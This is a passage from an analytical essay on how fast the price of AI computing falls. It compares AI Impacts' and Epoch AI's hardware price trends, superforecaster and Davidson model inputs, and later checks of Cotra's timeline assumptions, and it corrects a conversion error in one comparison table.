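Of AI Impacts' three series, the FMA series measures the arithmetic most relevant to training. Excluding the one-off gain from Tensor Cores, price per FLOPS in that series fell tenfold about every 8.2 years, almost the same as Cotra's 8.3. The agreement is encouraging, but it could easily be a coincidence because the data cover so few years.

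### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. One question asked for the lowest price of one GFLOPS "with a widely-used processor" at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, in 2021 dollars. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' median forecasts implied the price would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, whereas Cotra assumed 2.5 years. The superforecasters' most aggressive forecasts implied a halving time of 2.6 years, and their most conservative implied 7.5 years.

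The question differed slightly from Cotra's because it was about a chip's retail price at launch, so the forecasts left out bulk discounts and improvements in utilisation. According to Hadshar, they also left out gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and more local memory, which explains much of the short-run difference. Over the longer run, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether technologies like optical computing would arrive.

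The superforecasters' halving time of 4.1 years is equivalent to a tenfold fall every 13.6 years. The right comparison in AI Impacts' study is therefore the trend in release prices, which fell at a rate of tenfold every 13.5 years in 2011–2019. The superforecasters may not have reasoned from that trend, but their forecast amounts to expecting it to continue until 2050.

There are good reasons not to put much weight on the forecasts. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the question, and according to one team's summary, many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted prices higher than those already achieved. This mistake would not necessarily affect the predicted rate of decline, since their later prices may be too high by the same factor. But if only the 2024 prices were wrong, and were twice as high as they should have been, correcting them would raise the implied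 halving time from 4.1 years to 4.9.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The price trend explains only a small part of this shift. In the simplified model above, changing the doubling time from 2.5 to 4.1 years moves the date from 2050 to 2056. Spending made a much larger difference, because the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and that cost to double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition.

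With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median answer in a survey after the tournament was 3.75%, so they did not necessarily believe the 2090 date. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth of more than 15% in a year. Most of their scepticism evidently came from something other than GPU prices.

### Davidson's model of hardware research

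Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made the price of computing depend on global spending on hardware research, whereas Cotra and the superforecasters treated its decline as independent of that spending. He used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cheaper computing shortens that period, and AI that helps design chips makes computing cheaper.

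Davidson fitted an economic growth model to historical data on research spending and FLOP per dollar. In the model, every doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending had recently grown by about 5% a year, which corresponds to 25% growth in FLOP per dollar, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

Davidson expected annual research spending to grow 17% a year once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. If cumulative spending grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But because the cumulative total includes decades of past research, its growth rate would take about eight years to reach even 10%. Davidson therefore forecast a doubling time of about 3 years at first, which would gradually shorten.

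The choice of price series therefore matters more here than in Cotra's model, because an error in the measured trend also changes the estimated return on all future research. Suppose we calculated the return by dividing a recent growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the 5% growth in cumulative spending. AI Impacts' single-precision trend of 13.5% a year would give 2.7 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending, and the FMA trend would give 9.2. If cumulative spending then grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would double every 1.5 years using the single-precision trend and every five months using the FMA trend. Davidson's fit to historical data would not change in exactly this way, but it has the same weakness, in that a one-off gain from new number formats looks like a permanently high return on research.

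Davidson's median date for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same training requirements. Davidson's starting price trend cannot explain the difference, since its 3-year doubling time is slightly slower than Cotra's. Davidson attributed the difference to a higher limit on spending, to AI speeding up research, and to the possibility of automating work sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run trained AI systems.

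## Later measurements, 2022 to 2026

AI Impacts' data end in January 2020. The research group Epoch AI has since measured the price of AI computing several times. In 2022, it estimated that the price of computing on GPUs in general was falling about twice as fast as in AI Impacts' single-precision trend. In 2026, it estimated that the price of computing on the chips AI companies buy was falling about three times as fast as in that trend.

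### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

For their 2022 study, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged the Median Group's list of GPUs with a larger academic dataset and removed the duplicates, leaving 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They divided each card's peak single-precision speed by its launch price, then fitted an exponential to all 470 results and to smaller groups of them.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval | Tenfold time (years) |
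|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 8.2 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 9.8 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 6.9 |
| Half precision | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | 7.6 |

Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's assumption, and thought anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible. It gave little weight to the faster figure for GPUs used in machine learning, because laboratories may have started buying better cards and, with only 26 GPU models, the difference from the general trend was not statistically significant.

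AI Impacts found that single-precision FLOPS per dollar took 17 years to grow tenfold (a doubling time of 5.1 years), compared with 8.2 years in Epoch AI's main estimate. Much of the gap comes from the choice of cards and prices. AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing on sale at each date, whereas Epoch AI's main estimate counts every model equally, including cards that were poor value when they came out. Keeping only the best-value card of each month raises Epoch AI's tenfold time to 9.8 years. AI Impacts also preferred later shop prices, and using launch prices instead lowers its tenfold time to 12.5 years. Together, these two changes narrow the gap from 8.8 years to 2.7.

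The rest may come from the years covered. AI Impacts ignored launch prices from before late 2007 because it suspected that the steep fall in that period reflected missing data, while Epoch AI's series starts in 2006. A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's study thought that the points before 2008 followed a different pattern, and guessed by eye that the later ones would give a doubling time of more than four years. That would mean a tenfold time of over 13 years, close to the 13.5 years AI Impacts found for 2011–2019. The guess is weak evidence, but points at the ends of a series have the most influence on its slope, so a separate fit from 2008 would have been a useful check.

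### The nine data points

Epoch AI found no significant difference between its half-precision and single-precision trends. It contrasted this with the 1.8-year doubling time it attributed to AI Impacts for half-precision FMAs. In a footnote, it suggested that AI Impacts got this fast result because it tracked only the cheapest hardware, which left nine data points, too few for a confident estimate.

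This is a good objection to the launch-price series, because nine points are too few to estimate a slope reliably, especially when the cards with Tensor Cores all come near the end. It is weaker against the estimate AI Impacts preferred, a tenfold fall in price per FLOPS every 4.5 years, which used shop prices. The shop-price series has about 60 points, one minimum for every 30 days over five years.

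However, the 60 points are not independent. A card that stays the cheapest for a year accounts for twelve of them, and the whole series may contain only a handful of different GPUs. If AI Impacts' bootstrap resampled the points one at a time, its interval of 4 to 5.2 years is too narrow. The shop prices address the complaint about the number of observations, but not the small number of Tensor Core cards on the market before 2020.

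### A conversion error

The 1.8-year figure is wrong. Epoch AI's comparison table gives AI Impacts' times for a tenfold improvement as 14.7, 10.0 and 6.1 years. AI Impacts reported that launch prices per FLOPS fell by about 17%, 26% and 46% a year. Treating these falls in price as equal percentage rises in FLOPS per dollar produces Epoch AI's numbers. For single precision, 1 / log10(1.17) gives 14.7 years instead of the correct 12.4.

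| Arithmetic | Yearly fall in launch price | Tenfold time if misread as a rise | Correct tenfold time | AI Impacts' rounded figure | AI Impacts' headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 17% | 14.7 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Half precision | 26% | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8 | 10 |
| Half-precision FMA | 46% | 6.1 | 3.7 | 4 | 5 |

This explanation is an inference from the two sets of figures, but it reproduces all three tenfold times to the last digit, as well as the doubling times of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years in Epoch AI's table. The 4.4-year figure matters most because Epoch AI's summary table gives it as Bergal's result. The correct doubling time for that series is 3.7 years, and AI Impacts' headline estimate is equivalent to 5.1 years.

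Correcting the error removes the disagreement about ordinary half precision, because AI Impacts' launch prices then give a doubling time of 2.3 years, the same as Epoch AI's. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI's interval runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

For FMAs, the correction widens the disagreement. The doubling time becomes 1.1 years, about the same as in "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. Epoch AI thought Huang's law greatly overstated progress. But Epoch's half-precision data probably left out Tensor Core speeds, in which case Epoch and AI Impacts' FMA series were not measuring the same thing.

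### Single precision as a measure of AI hardware

A later comment on the forum version, apparently by one of the authors, called Epoch AI's study technically accurate but possibly "slightly wrong / misleading". The commenter argued that single precision is the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that single-precision performance per dollar was still doubling every 2.1 years for machine learning chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. But these figures leave out the gain from using half precision, which on chips with Tensor Cores ran about 8 times as fast as single precision on average, and 15 times as fast on Nvidia's H100. Single-precision speed had been doubling every 2.3 years, and at that rate an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress.

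The best buy also depends on the number format. AMD's RX 7900 XTX offered the most single-precision computing per dollar of the machine learning chips in the dataset. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value.

The RX 7900 XTX also allows a rough test of AI Impacts' slow trend after 2020. Epoch AI estimated that the card provides 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over a two-year life, which is equivalent to $0.015 per GFLOPS. That is half the record low of $0.03 that AI Impacts found for 2017. AMD launched the card in December 2022, so the price took about five and a half years to halve, close to the 5.1 years implied by AI Impacts' trend. If the price had halved every 2.5 years, it would have fallen to about $0.0065. The test is rough because $0.03 is a rounded figure, the two prices are in dollars of different years, and some other card may have been cheaper per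 GFLOPS. Still, it suggests that single-precision computing on the cheapest cards kept improving slowly while AI hardware improved much faster.

### AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025

Large AI developers buy data-centre chips, which the retail prices AI Impacts used hardly covered. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, estimated the trend for the leading chips. A 30% yearly gain is a tenfold gain every 8.8 years. Epoch AI calculated the chips' prices by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the prices include the equipment that connects the chips.

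In 2026 Epoch AI published a broader estimate using sales and prices for 24 chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The doubling time is 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold / total spending on them

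so a chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but accounted for only $1.6 billion of about $60 billion in spending. Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much and accounted for $32 billion, so it had far more influence on the average.

Epoch AI measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and both give the same score of 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second. Switching to shorter numbers therefore does not count as progress in itself. A developer who can switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers may gain another doubling in speed that this measure leaves out.

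The 49% figure is an average over two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s and the closely related H200s. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300), which grew from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year.

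Longer comparisons give similar rates to the three years of data, which contain one change of generation and would normally be a poor basis for a trend. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which is also 49% a year. Part of that gain came from the introduction of Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked. The V100 had them, and PC Gamer gave its price as roughly $15,000 in early 2018. Measured from that price, the gain is about 14-fold in seven and a half years, or tenfold every 6.5 years. This estimate depends on a single price, but it suggests that rapid progress continued after the switch to Tensor Cores.

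At 49% a year, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years, with an interval of 4.5 to 7.5. This is close to AI Impacts' 5 years for FMAs and far below its 17 years for single precision.

The two studies measured different things, so their agreement doesn't show that the FMA trend continued. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest offers on graphics cards in online shops, while Epoch AI tracked the average dollar spent on data-centre chips. AI Impacts also recorded discounts on older cards, whereas Epoch AI gave nearly every chip one price for its whole life. Without the one-off gain from Tensor Cores, AI Impacts' FMA tenfold time was about 8.2 years, so Epoch AI's chips improved faster than the earlier data would have suggested. Some of that improvement may still come from giving more of the chip to matrix arithmetic, which the bit-width adjustment does not correct for.

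Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. This makes the Google and Amazon chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. It does not seem to have inflated the trend, however. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips.

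A bigger concern is that all these figures use peak speeds. Epoch AI found in 2023 that memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can fetch data, was doubling only about every four years. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for data will have gained less than the index implies.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gave the same estimate of 49% a year. But prices were rising by then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15% from early next year*, reported that a memory shortage would raise the prices of many servers with Nvidia's newest chips by more than 15%, and that Amazon's cloud business had already raised its GPU prices by 20%. A 15% price rise would cancel about four months of progress at 49% a year, or a year of progress at AI Impacts' single-precision rate.

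### How the timeline models' price assumptions have fared

In February 2026, Scott Alexander checked Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used 2025 work by John Crox, who had updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander judged both forecasters "pretty close" on spending and FLOP per dollar. Their serious mistake was to expect algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

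Alexander also says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This is probably a mistake, since the figure is the same as the measured growth in physical computation, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.3-fold. If so, the forecasts were further off than Alexander suggests.

Crox wrote before Epoch AI published the 49% estimate, which makes Cotra's price assumption look a little too slow. Cotra assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, which gives a fourfold gain in five years. The measured rate gives 7.3-fold, so Cotra was too low by a factor of 1.8. For algorithms, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 3.7-fold and an actual gain of 243-fold, an error of about 65-fold. Using AI Impacts' single-precision trend would have roughly doubled the price error, to a factor of 3.7, while its FMA trend would have been slightly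 too fast. None of these price trends would have come close to offsetting the error about algorithms.

These comparisons cover only the growth rate, and Cotra's estimate of the starting level was less accurate. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or 8.8 × 10^10 FLOPS at 16 bits. Over three years at Cotra's original utilisation of one third, that comes to 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, seven times Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025. At the one-half utilisation Cotra suggested in 2022, it comes to 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP, very near the revised forecast of 3.8 × 10^18. Adding the cost of servers and electricity would lower both results, but the 2022 revision was clearly a large improvement.

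According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox's version of Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030. About half of the change from the original date came from faster growth in computation and algorithms, and the rest came from Crox's much lower estimate of how much computation such a system would need.

Alexander also returned to an objection about prices by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue. Alexander replied that AI seemed on track to reach the goal before Moore's law broke down, so the assumption had not mattered much. His reply is reasonable if the required computation is fairly small, but Nostalgebraist's point holds for very large training runs, whose dates depend much more on the price trend.

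Astral Codex Ten quotes Hobbhahn, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2022 study, as saying that Cotra's model made overconfident forecasts because it used a single halving time for computing prices instead of a range that could change over time. The measurements support this criticism, since estimates of how long prices take to fall tenfold vary from about 5 to 17 years, depending on the hardware, the prices and the arithmetic used.
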